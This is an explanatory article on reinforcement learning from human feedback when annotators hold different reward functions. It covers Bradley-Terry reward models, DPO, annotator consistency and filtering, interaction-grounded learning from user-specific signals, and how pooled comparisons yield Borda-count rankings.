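# Learning from user feedback when people hold different reward functions for the same agent

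## How one agent comes to face many reward functions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI agent from people's judgements of its behaviour. A developer shows people two answers from a chatbot, or two short clips of a robot, asks which is better, and trains the agent to produce more of what they chose. The people who give these judgements are called annotators, and they may also be among the users the agent later acts for. People within each group want different things, but the standard method fits a single reward function to all the judgements. Research on learning from several users concerns how much pooled feedback can reveal about what these people want, and what the agent should do once it is clear that they disagree.

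### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) for the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a) that scores each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how things got there. A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards,

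E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Take a household robot that serves three residents, Ana, Ben and Chloe. It is evening and the kitchen floor is dirty. The robot can vacuum now, or wait until noon, when everyone is out. Vacuuming leaves the floor clean nine times in ten and drains a third of the battery, whoever happens to be at home. Those facts belong to the transition rule, and they are the same for all three residents. The rewards are another matter. Suppose that the rest of the week goes the same way whatever the robot does tonight, and that the residents score the two actions like this:

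| | Vacuum now | Wait until noon |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who hates crumbs | +2 | 0 |
| Ben, who goes to bed early | −4 | 0 |
| Chloe, who mildly prefers a clean floor | +1 | 0 |

The best policy for Ana has the agent vacuum tonight, while the best policy for Ben has it wait. The kitchen is one environment with three reward functions, but the usual definition allows only one.

Textbook examples tend to hide the fact that people can want different things from the same agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the subject with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. That target reflects one person's preference. A second occupant who sleeps best at 64°F needs a different reward function, even though the heater and the room are the same.

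### From comparisons to a trained policy

Nobody has a formula for a tactful reply or a good summary, but most people find it much easier to compare two attempts than to write the ideal one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) based a training method on such comparisons. A person watched two short clips of an agent at work and marked one as better, marked them as equally good, or declined to compare them. The researchers left out the pairs that the person declined to compare and fitted a reward function to explain the remaining judgments.

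The method became famous through language models. Developers simplify the decision process by treating the prompt x as the state and the whole answer y as the action. The episode ends after that one action, so there are usually no transitions to learn and no discounting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that later work treats as standard, which was used for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

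First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples on some 13,000 prompts. The resulting policy already behaves roughly like an assistant, and it is the reference policy, π_ref, in what follows.

Next come the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 further prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on them, which is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a word. The link between that number and a human choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

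P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′. If the two rewards are equal it is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' points giving one player's chance of beating the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

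−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. This loss is close to zero when the winner has a much higher score, and it grows steadily when the model has the pair the wrong way round.

The formula uses only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. This is harmless with one person but awkward with two, because Ana's comparisons don't determine where her zero lies relative to Ben's.

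The last step trains the policy to earn a high score from the reward model without straying far from where it started:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the price of drifting away. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on the sort of answers that annotators compared. A policy free to roam can find strange answers that score well and please nobody, or can settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

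π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β gives more of the probability to answers with higher rewards. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one gets 73% of the probability at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 0.2.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can invert this solution to find the reward function that would make a given policy optimal: r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Z term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. This leaves a loss on the policy alone, so a developer can train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). In their experiments, on models of up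 to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the longer pipeline. Lambert reports that several later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler. The choice between DPO and the longer pipeline matters little for the question of many users, because both rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which leaves out who made each choice.

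As of 2026, preference training is one of several training stages. Much of the reinforcement learning in current recipes uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Preference training is used for style and other qualities that are hard to check, which are probably also the ones people disagree about most.

### One reward for everybody

None of the formulas above contains a symbol for the person who made the judgement. In their survey of the statistics of the field, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, spell out what this implies: all annotators share the same underlying preference mechanism, and it makes no difference who supplies a label. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, put the same point as an average:

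P(y ≻ y′ | x) = the average, over users u, of P(y ≻ y′ | x, u)

They write that fitting one reward function to this average is like assuming a single user who holds the average opinion. This discards the spread around the average, so the fitted model is the same whether an even split means that everyone is indifferent or that two camps flatly disagree.

InstructGPT offers mixed evidence on how wrong it is in practice to assume that people share one reward function. Its annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry model produces disagreement even among people with identical rewards. If two annotators with the same reward function each pick the better answer 84% of the time, they will agree about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the choices of the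 fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for annotators whose judgements were in the training data, so these annotators had a good deal in common. This is weak evidence about the public at large, because the annotators worked from the researchers' instructions and had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, their agreement with the researchers. To save money, most comparisons were also judged by only one contractor, so most of the dataset cannot show where two people would have disagreed.

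Dropping the assumption takes one extra symbol. Leaving out the prompt to keep the line short, user u prefers y to y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′ | u) = σ( r(y; u) − r(y′; u) )

Each user now has their own reward function. If these functions are all identical, the formula reduces to the standard one, so writing it this way loses nothing in principle, although a model with more to learn may need more data. In practice, each comparison needs a label for the person who made it. Barreto and colleagues point out that the label can be an anonymous number, and that whoever collected the data already had this information.

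In their example of what goes wrong without the label, someone asks a subjective question with two possible answers; 51% of the audience prefer the first and 49% the second. An agent that cannot tell users apart can either always give the majority answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

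The standard pipeline produces one of these options, or something between them, without anyone having chosen it. A reward model that fits the 51/49 split exactly gives the first answer an advantage of log(51/49), or about 0.04. Suppose the reference policy finds both answers equally likely. At β = 1, the trained policy gives the first answer 51% of the time, which is sampling in proportion. At β = 0.01, it gives that answer 98% of the time, which is nearly majority rule. Developers set β to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, but their choice also determines how often the policy gives the answer the minority prefers. With more than two answers, the pooled reward is even harder to interpret, because it can resemble the Borda count, a voting tally, more than any one person's reward.

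Barreto and colleagues generalise the example into a game. A player picks one of two answers, and then a randomly drawn user accepts or rejects it. A player who must pick before knowing the user does best by choosing the more popular answer, which succeeds 51% of the time here, while a player who knows the user first succeeds every time. The gap narrows if users are less certain. When each user picks their own camp's answer only 80% of the time, the success rates become 50.6% and 80%. The gap disappears when everyone has the same preferences. In this game, knowing the user never lowers the success rate, and how much it helps depends on how much people's preferences differ.

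### Three separate aims

In the game, each user gets their own answer, so nobody has to live with an answer meant for someone else. A chatbot is often in the same position, and the 51/49 problem mostly disappears once it has learned which group a user belongs to. But a household robot cannot vacuum for Ana and keep quiet for Ben in the same kitchen on the same evening. "Learning from many users" therefore covers at least three aims, and a method that serves one of them can be useless for another.

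One aim is to learn what the users share, including how the environment responds to actions and the features their rewards are built from, such as noise and clean floors. Data from users who disagree can be used for this, because an evening of vacuuming that Ben hated is as informative about the battery as one that Ana enjoyed.

Learning what each user wants is a different task, and other people's data helps with it only indirectly. Barreto and colleagues treat a person's reward as a weighted sum of shared features, with weights specific to that person. Ana and Ben, for example, both notice noise and crumbs but give them different weights. Pooled data can be used to learn the features, but learning much about Ben's weights requires data on his own choices or those of people known to resemble him.

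Then someone has to decide what the agent does when the rewards conflict. More data may not help with this. The robot could know all three reward functions in the table above exactly and still need a rule for choosing what to do tonight. A majority vote favours vacuuming, which two of the three residents prefer. Adding up the scores gives −1 for vacuuming and 0 for waiting, which favours Ben, provided that one point means the same to him as to Ana. Both methods are aggregation rules, which turn several people's rewards into one choice, and picking between them is a judgement about fairness.

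Published papers do not always state what their methods are meant to achieve. Barreto and colleagues sort earlier work into methods that look for one compromise policy and methods that fit a policy to each user, and the two kinds have different standards of success. Liu and colleagues think the main statistical difficulty is deciding, before any fitting, whether to estimate average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility, or some robust aggregate. Ouyang and colleagues had already concluded in 2022 that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggested models that each group could condition on its own preferences, but noted that such models might still affect people outside the group.

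## Telling different preferences from different ways of answering

Fitting a separate reward function to each user makes sense only if their rewards differ. Two people can give opposite answers to the same question because one of them was tired, had no opinion, or read the question differently, or because both would have been happy with either answer. If a developer treats all disagreement as preference, each person gets an agent fitted partly to answers that don't reflect what they want. If the developer treats it all as error, the agent averages away real differences between people.

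### When some people answer more consistently than others

Annotators differ in how carefully they read and how well they know the subject. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common way to model this, which gives each annotator u a consistency parameter c_u and multiplies the reward gap by it:

P(y ≻ y′ | u) = σ( c_u · ( r(y) − r(y′) ) )

Here everyone has the same reward r, but some people choose the better answer more reliably than others. Someone with c_u = 0 picks at random, and someone with a very high c_u almost always picks the better answer.

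When the rewards of two answers differ by 1, a person with a consistency of 0.5 chooses the better one 62% of the time, and a person with a consistency of 3 chooses it 95% of the time. If the annotators divide equally between these two levels, the better answer wins 79% of the pooled comparisons. It would also win 79% if everyone had a consistency of 1 but wanted different things, with 82% having a reward gap of 3 in favour of this answer and 18% having an equally large gap against it. The share would be the same again if everyone had a consistency of 1 and a gap of 1.31 in favour of this answer.

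Asking people the same question again helps separate these cases. A person who chooses one of two answers with probability p will repeat their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², if they don't remember their first answer.

| Population | Pooled share | Same person agrees with themselves | Two random people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward, consistency of 0.5 or 3 | 79% | 72% | 67% |
| Opposite rewards, equal consistency | 79% | 91% | 67% |
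| Same reward, equal consistency | 79% | 67% | 67% |

People agree with each other 67% of the time in every case, so we cannot tell from this rate why they disagree. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how often each annotator would have given the same answer if asked again.

Repeating a question reveals only the product of a person's consistency and their reward gap. Someone with a consistency of 0.5 and a gap of 1 answers exactly like someone with a consistency of 1 and a gap of 0.5. So on a single question, a careless person can look the same as a careful person with a milder preference, and the first row of the table could also describe people whose rewards differ in strength.

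Varying the questions helps tell these two cases apart. If two people share a reward function, the log-odds of one person's choices are a fixed multiple of the other's on every question, and in the example that multiple is 6. If they favour the same answer on one question but opposite answers on another, their rewards must differ within this model, because no pair of positive consistencies could produce that pattern from a shared reward function.

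Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer adds less information than one might hope. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong judgements predict another annotator's choice, using *HelpSteer3*, a public dataset in which annotators grade the strength of each preference. When all the other annotators favoured the same answer, the held-out annotator was about 4 percentage points more likely to agree if the others' preferences were strong than if they were weak. According to the paper, such data cannot distinguish a larger reward gap from one that is only larger relative to the noise.

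The consistency model can also miss opposed tastes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate one shared reward and a consistency that varies with annotator characteristics such as age. They fix part of the consistency formula in advance because the data alone cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the scale of the consistencies. Doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction. Their model allows negative consistency, which they interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

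That interpretation is reasonable when an answer is right or wrong, but not for matters of taste. If the shared reward is Ana's, with +2 for vacuuming tonight, then Ben's −4 corresponds to a consistency of −2. The formula fits his choices perfectly, but under that interpretation he is a bad judge of what Ana wants. Using one number per person is also a problem, according to Liu, Shi and Sun, because the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

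### How often people disagree with themselves

The few available retests suggest that people often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we treat these as two-way choices made with equal consistency, participants picked the answer they favoured about 80% of the time in each session. Judgements of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where people had called one answer much better.

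*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) retests participants as part of its data collection. Every participant judges possible robot actions twice in the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios, and those whose answers are more stable get more weight in the combined result. Using the same scenarios for everyone matters because otherwise a person who got harder ones would look less consistent.

Twenty repeats give only a rough measurement of one person's self-agreement. If the true rate is 72%, the measured rate could easily fall between about 52% and 92%. That precision is enough to identify people who answer at random, but not to rank everyone else.

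### Opinions that form while answering

Using a consistency parameter means assuming that there is a reward underneath the noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that often there isn't. They draw on a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Converse called these non-attitudes, because people without an opinion were answering to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

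The paper separates non-attitudes, where there is no underlying preference to recover, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A constructed preference still carries some information. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. The other two categories are measurement artefacts, such as misread questions, and genuine preferences, which should stay the same when the question is reworded or asked on another date.

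Ghafouri and colleagues looked for each of these in two datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people in 75 countries, some of whom rated an identical exchange more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They selected these cases for inconsistency, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes can't be generalised to all ratings. The classification also relied on judgement, and some scores may have differed because of the conversation around the exchange.

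Their other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompts were repeated, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that made nearly the same request in different words. In three such pairs, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Carelessness probably explains part of this, but the paper reports that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

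### What filtering does, and whom it removes

One remedy is to drop the inconsistent annotators. According to the same paper's abstract, doing this in PluriHarms flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

PluriHarms has no retests, so the researchers measured inconsistency as a ratio. They divided the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the spread expected from random groups of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how the person rates. When they split the annotators at the median, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that difference.

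To produce the labels, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of only consistent annotators changed 17 of the 150 labels, and panels of only inconsistent annotators changed 11. These add up to 28 changes, or just under 19%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. Filtering out the inconsistent half alone changed about 11% of the labels, which is still a lot for a step that many teams would regard as data cleaning.

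It is less clear that the filter removed noise. A person who considers anything about self-harm dangerous will have a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a worried question from a request for instructions will have a higher one. The second person would probably also call fewer prompts harmful, and the data fit this, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the mean harm rating. The filter may therefore have selected people by how they judge harm rather than by how carefully they answer.

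The main objection to filtering is that it can remove a minority's views under the name of quality control. Ghafouri and colleagues offer a partial reply. They tested whether demographic, political and psychological traits predict inconsistency and found little or no effect, so their filter would not remove any such group wholesale. But traits are a poor proxy for opinions here. Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits alone explain only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, although several have a reliable effect. A filter can therefore remove most of the permissive raters even if it is neutral between men and women, or between liberals and conservatives.

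The objection applies fully to filters based on agreement with the majority or with the researchers, as in the screening of InstructGPT's annotators. It has less force against filters based on real retests, which a person with unusual but settled views passes easily. But even retests introduce a bias, because people with mild preferences contradict themselves more often than people with strong ones. Removing those who contradict themselves therefore leaves a group with stronger preferences than the public has.

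Giving unstable answers less weight is milder than deleting them, and Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend reviewing flagged annotators by hand before excluding anyone. They leave open whether either step produces a better reward model. Because so much depends on the choice of filter, it seems wise to keep the raw judgements and report results with and without filtering.

### Ambiguous questions and acceptable answers

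Retests don't show whether people understood a question differently. Suppose the robot asks whether it did a good job last night. Ana thinks the question is about the floor and says yes, while Ben thinks it is about the noise and says no. They will give the same answers next week. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. They advise interviewing some annotators about how they understood the question and replacing broad criteria with specific ones. If Ana and Ben agree when the robot asks about dirt and noise separately, they agreed all along about what happened. They may still differ in how much they care about each, and that difference is worth modelling.

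People can also choose different answers because they would accept both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Forcing people to choose one produces a winner and a loser, even if most people would accept either.

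To measure this, the researchers recruited 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. One of the three response positions had the top answer on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted its answer on 73. Keeping only the top answer would have made that position look marginal.

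The finding that 79% of the prompts had two or more majority-approved answers shows that people are often content with several answers, but it is weak evidence that these answers reflect distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of everything they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The argument for distinct viewpoints depends instead on the participants' written reasons.

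The study did not train a reward model. A Bradley-Terry model would not necessarily discard the runner-up, since it would give two equally popular answers equal rewards, and the trained policy could produce both. But it cannot represent whether both are good or both are bad, because it uses only differences in reward. Asking users separately whether each answer is acceptable supplies this information. When users find both acceptable, the agent can satisfy everyone without learning who prefers which.

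### Signals that mean different things from different people

Many systems learn from clicks, reactions or silence instead of answers to a question, and the meaning of these signals varies from user to user. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time, and another in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones. A system that counts clicks as reward will treat the disliked articles as liked and the difference in click rates as a difference in preference.

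Interaction-grounded learning treats the reward as hidden. The agent sees a context x, which includes the user, takes an action a, and receives a signal y. It never observes the reward r. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, introduced the problem with examples such as a prosthetic arm adapting to its wearer's signals. They assumed that the signal depends only on the reward, so that every user expresses satisfaction in the same way. Maghakian and colleagues relax this to

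y ⊥ a | x, r

which means that once we know the user and how satisfied they are, the signal carries no further information about the action. Each user can have their own code, but must use it for everything.

The agent then works backwards. It tries actions at random and learns to predict, from the user and the signal, which action it had taken. The authors call this inverse kinematics, a term from robotics for inferring a movement from its result. Under the assumption above,

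P(a | y, x) = Σ_r P(r | y, x) · P(r | a, x) · P(a | x) / P(r | x)

Suppose the signal reveals the reward exactly, and random actions leave the user indifferent (r = 0) more than half the time. When r = 0, the formula reduces to P(r = 0 | a, x) · P(a | x) / P(r = 0 | x). The first factor is at most 1 and the denominator is above ½, so the result is less than 2 · P(a | x). So if seeing the signal raises an action's probability to more than twice P(a | x), the user was not indifferent.

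Suppose a robot tries ten cleaning times at random. Ana likes only 8 p.m. and says "thanks" only when she is pleased. Ben likes only noon, when he says nothing, and he says a sarcastic "thanks" at any other time. After Ana's "thanks", the probability that the robot cleaned at 8 p.m. rises from 10% to 100%. Ben's silence does the same for noon, while his "thanks" raises the probability of each of the other nine times only to 11%. The rule finds the right time for both people, even though no one tells the robot what "thanks" means.

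The method works because satisfaction is rare. If Ben liked nine of the ten times, his "thanks" would mark the one he disliked, and the robot would mistake it for approval. Strong dislike can be as rare as strong approval, so Maghakian and colleagues use three reward levels and require at least one signal that never follows satisfaction, such as a click on a dislike button. On data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, the two-level version increased dislikes by about 34% compared with the existing system. The three-level version roughly matched the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had designed by hand.

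These experiments came without a theoretical guarantee. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proved one for two reward levels in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. With a sharp threshold, a small error in an estimated probability can switch the inferred reward from 0 to 1, so they replaced the threshold with a gradual ramp. With exact probabilities, their estimate never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action, so maximising it leads to the right policy. The total reward lost while learning grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

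*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026), from the same group, extends the method to tasks with several steps, where the user reacts only at the end. It assumes that the signal depends on the user, the final state and the reward, but not on the path taken. The agent first learns how to get to each final state it can reach reliably. It then tries random last actions in those states to learn what the signals mean, and uses the inferred rewards to train a policy for the whole task. In some final states every action is equally good or bad, so the agent can't infer the reward from the signals and the designer has to supply a value. The loss grows faster than with the earlier method, roughly as T^(3/4), because the agent also has to learn how to reach the states.

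The researchers tested this on an artificial three-step task in which the signal had the opposite meaning in 30% of episodes. The agent's average reward approached 0.7, where the best possible was 0.729. On two-turn dialogues about booking restaurants and films, it reached 0.95 out of 1. Both tests are small, and a language model generated the wrong options in the dialogues.

All the personalised versions assume that users express themselves consistently, which Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. Someone might click on sports stories because they enjoy them and on political stories because they are angry. Their clicks would then make political stories more likely in hindsight, and the rule could count the anger as satisfaction. Some assumption of this sort is necessary, because the problem would be unsolvable if signals could depend on the content in any way.

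## What a single reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Some disagreement usually remains after a developer has dealt with careless choices and misread questions, because people want different things. Standard training pools everyone's comparisons and fits one Bradley-Terry model to them. If there are only two responses, the model gives the higher score to the one that more people chose. With three or more, the scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, and the top score can go to a response that few people strongly want.

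### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example, and the instructions the annotator was following are another. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count:

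B(a) = the average, over all options b, of P(a ≻ b)

Here P(a ≻ b) is the chance that a wins a comparison with b when we don't know who is judging. An option's Borda count is near 1 if it beats almost everything and near 0 if it loses to almost everything. In an election, the Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below them, and ranking by total points produces the same order as ranking by this count.

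The proof is short. Training is finished when no small change to any score would lower the loss. For the score r(a), this means that

Σ_b [ σ( r(a) − r(b) ) − P(a ≻ b) ] = 0

The first term is the predicted win rate against b and the second is the actual one, so the model has to match each option's actual total. Raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so options with more wins must get higher scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

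The theorem assumes unlimited data and an even spread of comparisons. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that it may fail if some pairs are compared more often than others, as in a tournament where some players face only weak opponents. The theorem also assumes that the model can give every answer any score, but in practice the same parameters score all answers. Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model that adds up fixed features can therefore rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers it, because other comparisons dominate the fit. More generally, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data in KL divergence.

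### Why strong minority preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for them, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

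Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the reward by 1 point for 80% of customers and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%, the poorer students. Mentioning it then raises the average reward by 1.2 points. But if everyone chooses what they prefer, it wins only 20% of comparisons, and it would still win only 20% if the poorer students gained 1,000 points.

When people always choose the option they prefer, an option's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. A person's favourite ranks first however strongly they prefer it. Noisy choices reveal a little more about strength of preference, but they barely distinguish one large reward gap from another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the higher-reward option 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5, so widening the gap to 10 can hardly change their choices.

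*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with noisy choices between two answers. Nine in ten users give the first answer a reward of 1, and the rest find it offensive and give it −10. All users give the second answer 0.5. The first answer's average reward is −0.1, but it wins 56% of the comparisons, so a single reward model scores it higher.

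Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes desirable, since an agent that caters to whoever has the most extreme views could be dangerous. Their comparison describes how the pooled model differs from average reward, but doesn't settle which of the two a developer should want. A developer who wants the average reward can't recover it from anonymous comparisons alone, whatever the method.

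The pooled model can also rank options differently from the average reward when the majority agrees with the average. In another of their examples, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value option b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values option c at 2. Option a has the highest average, at 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and it wins a 60% majority against each of the others. But b beats c 90% of the time, which raises its Borda count to 0.60, against 0.57 for a, so the model ranks b first.

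The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same spread for every option. They can disagree when some options are more divisive than others.

### The three summaries

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of different lengths. They assume three user types, meaning groups of people who share a reward function, and make the types equally common:

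| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Medium has the lowest average reward, but it beats long slightly more than half the time:

P(medium ≻ long) = [ σ(1 − 4) + σ(1 − 0) + σ(1 − 0) ] / 3 = (0.047 + 0.731 + 0.731) / 3 = 0.503

The calculation for medium against short is the same with types A and B exchanged, and short and long tie with each other, so medium ranks first. Type A wants a long summary three times as strongly as types B and C each want to avoid one. However, A's strong preference moves its win rate only 45 points from an even split, while the mild preferences of B and C move theirs by 23 points each, for a total of 46.

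The fitted reward gap between medium summaries and the other two lengths is only about 0.013, but a low β magnifies it, as with the 51/49 split. If the reference policy assigns equal probability to all three lengths, a policy trained on the pooled reward at β = 0.01 produces medium summaries 64% of the time, while one trained on the average reward would almost never produce them.

Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that the model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. That wouldn't help here, because medium wins both of its contests, and its 50.3% majorities would count as unanimous.

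Whether a medium summary is the wrong choice depends on the goal. It gives everyone a reward of 1, whereas a short or long summary gives two of the three types nothing, so a developer who cares most about the worst-off user would also choose medium. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and report the classic criticism that it rewards bland ones. But the Borda count doesn't reliably protect the worst-off user, as the example of the offensive answer shows.

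### The ranking depends on what people compare

An option's Borda count measures how often it is preferred to the other options in a particular set, so it can change when the set changes. Shirali and colleagues imagine two equally common user types scoring three answers. Type A gives them 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, at 5.

In direct comparisons, the second answer narrowly beats the first, winning 50.2% of the time. But the first answer beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it only 52% of the time, so comparisons with the third answer improve the first's overall record relative to the second's. If the first two answers are sampled equally often, the model ranks the second highest when the third makes up less than about 3.7% of the answers sampled for comparison, and ranks the first highest when the third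 makes up more.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this, because a larger sample only measures the same win rates more precisely. If everyone had the same reward function, the ranking would be the same for any mix of alternatives.

For chatbots, annotators compare whatever answers a language model generated. The model might express one idea in twenty slightly different ways and another in only two. Halpern and colleagues explain that these near-duplicates can change the fitted rewards of other answers, although they add almost no information about what people want. One remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that twenty paraphrases together get roughly the weight of one distinct answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. With this weighting, adding a near-duplicate barely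 changes the rewards, but the developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

Shirali and colleagues examined how often the choice of comparisons might matter with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They divided respondents by party leaning and inferred each group's rewards from how often it chose each option. They then calculated the Borda ranking with all options sampled equally and looked for the smallest change in sampling that would alter it.

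For 306 questions, or 20%, some change in sampling would alter the ranking, and for 136 it would alter the top choice. In half of the 306, the change needed was less than 0.23 in total variation distance, the share of sampling probability that has to move between options. The researchers call this modest, but with four options it could mean moving nearly all of one option's comparisons to another. An accidental change of that size seems plausible when a language model generates the options, but less so in a carefully balanced dataset.

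One of the affected questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each political group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans, had the highest average reward. Shifting the sampling by 0.2 was enough to change the Borda winner.

For most questions, the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the political groups often answered similarly. The test is also limited as evidence about training data, because respondents picked one option from a list instead of comparing pairs, and because the method treats everyone in a political group as having the same rewards, which may hide disagreement within it.

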